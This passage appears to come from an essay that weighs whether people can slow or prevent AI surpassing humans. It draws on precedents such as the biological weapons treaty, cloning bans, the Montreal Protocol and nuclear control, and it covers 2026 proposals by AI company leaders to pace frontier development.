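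Experiments on other topics suggest that certainty can change attitudes. For *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a control group, people viewed the change more favourably when it was certain, but less favourably when there was a small chance it would not go ahead. If people react in the same way to forecasts of machine succession, calling it certain could reduce opposition, while calling it probable could increase it. But a lower speed limit is a minor nuisance, and people may react differently to a forecast that machines will replace them.

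A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could show all participants the same forecast about AI, tell half that nothing can change it and the other half that laws could affect its timing and form, and then ask which laws they support. Because stating an opinion takes little effort, researchers would also need to check whether participants later acted, for example by writing to a legislator.

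### Technologies that people held back

People have held back technologies several times, though each case was easier in some way than restraining AI would be. If restraint were never possible, the futurists would have been right whatever effect their words had.

Joy's favourite precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and a 1972 treaty banned them internationally. Joy explained that they take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them endangers itself. However, the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Giving up the weapons was also fairly easy, since generals doubted that they could use germs without harming their own side, and the weapons had no consumer market.

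Joy recognised that robotics and the other new technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test by its radioactivity, and military work on nuclear weapons was reasonably separate from commercial work, but the new technologies have no such separation. He thought checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, access to companies' secrets, and engineers willing to report their employers.

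Almost everyone has held back from cloning humans. Scientists in Scotland produced the sheep Dolly in 1996, and others cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible. Dozens of countries have banned it, and no one is confirmed to have done it. But cloning is unreliable, as Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and few people want it. A country with cloned citizens would gain nothing over its rivals, so the bans have not had to stop a race between countries.

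The chemicals that damage the ozone layer are a better test because they were profitable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined, governments have ended about 99% of their use. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which worked like the penalty in the earlier example of a race between rivals. When scientists traced new emissions of one banned chemical to eastern China in the late 2010s, Chinese authorities acted and the emissions fell.

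That success depended on conditions that AI lacks. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes that did the same job. There is no obvious substitute for a more intelligent machine, because its intelligence makes it both useful and dangerous.

The efforts to control nuclear weapons come closest to what Vinge feared. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy pointed out that the scientists at Los Alamos had started work for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but kept going after Germany surrendered. Competition with Germany cannot explain why they continued. Joy attributed this to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready.

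These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. They are much weaker evidence that people could prevent machine succession, because none of the technologies that people largely gave up promised such wealth and military power. They are better evidence that people can change when, where and how a technology spreads.

### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero" because he thought they needed no special materials and could be developed on a small scale. So far, this has not been true of the most powerful AI systems, which companies train on many thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use as much electricity as a town. Kurzweil's warning about driving work underground is also less convincing for projects of that size, though falling prices will make smaller ones easier to hide.

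In 2026 many of the people building these systems asked for help slowing down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

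In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that governments be able to block risky training and that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. His plan therefore leaves open whether and when machines will surpass people, and focuses on giving people time to check each step.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further on the first question. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. People who thought no one could influence the outcome would have no reason to propose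 this, except for show.

Vinge would have recognised the obstacles. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and in November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised it for doing so. The new proposals rely instead on governments or on agreements between rivals, but they too have met opposition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

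By early December the companies were also arguing over how to measure what they might limit. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.
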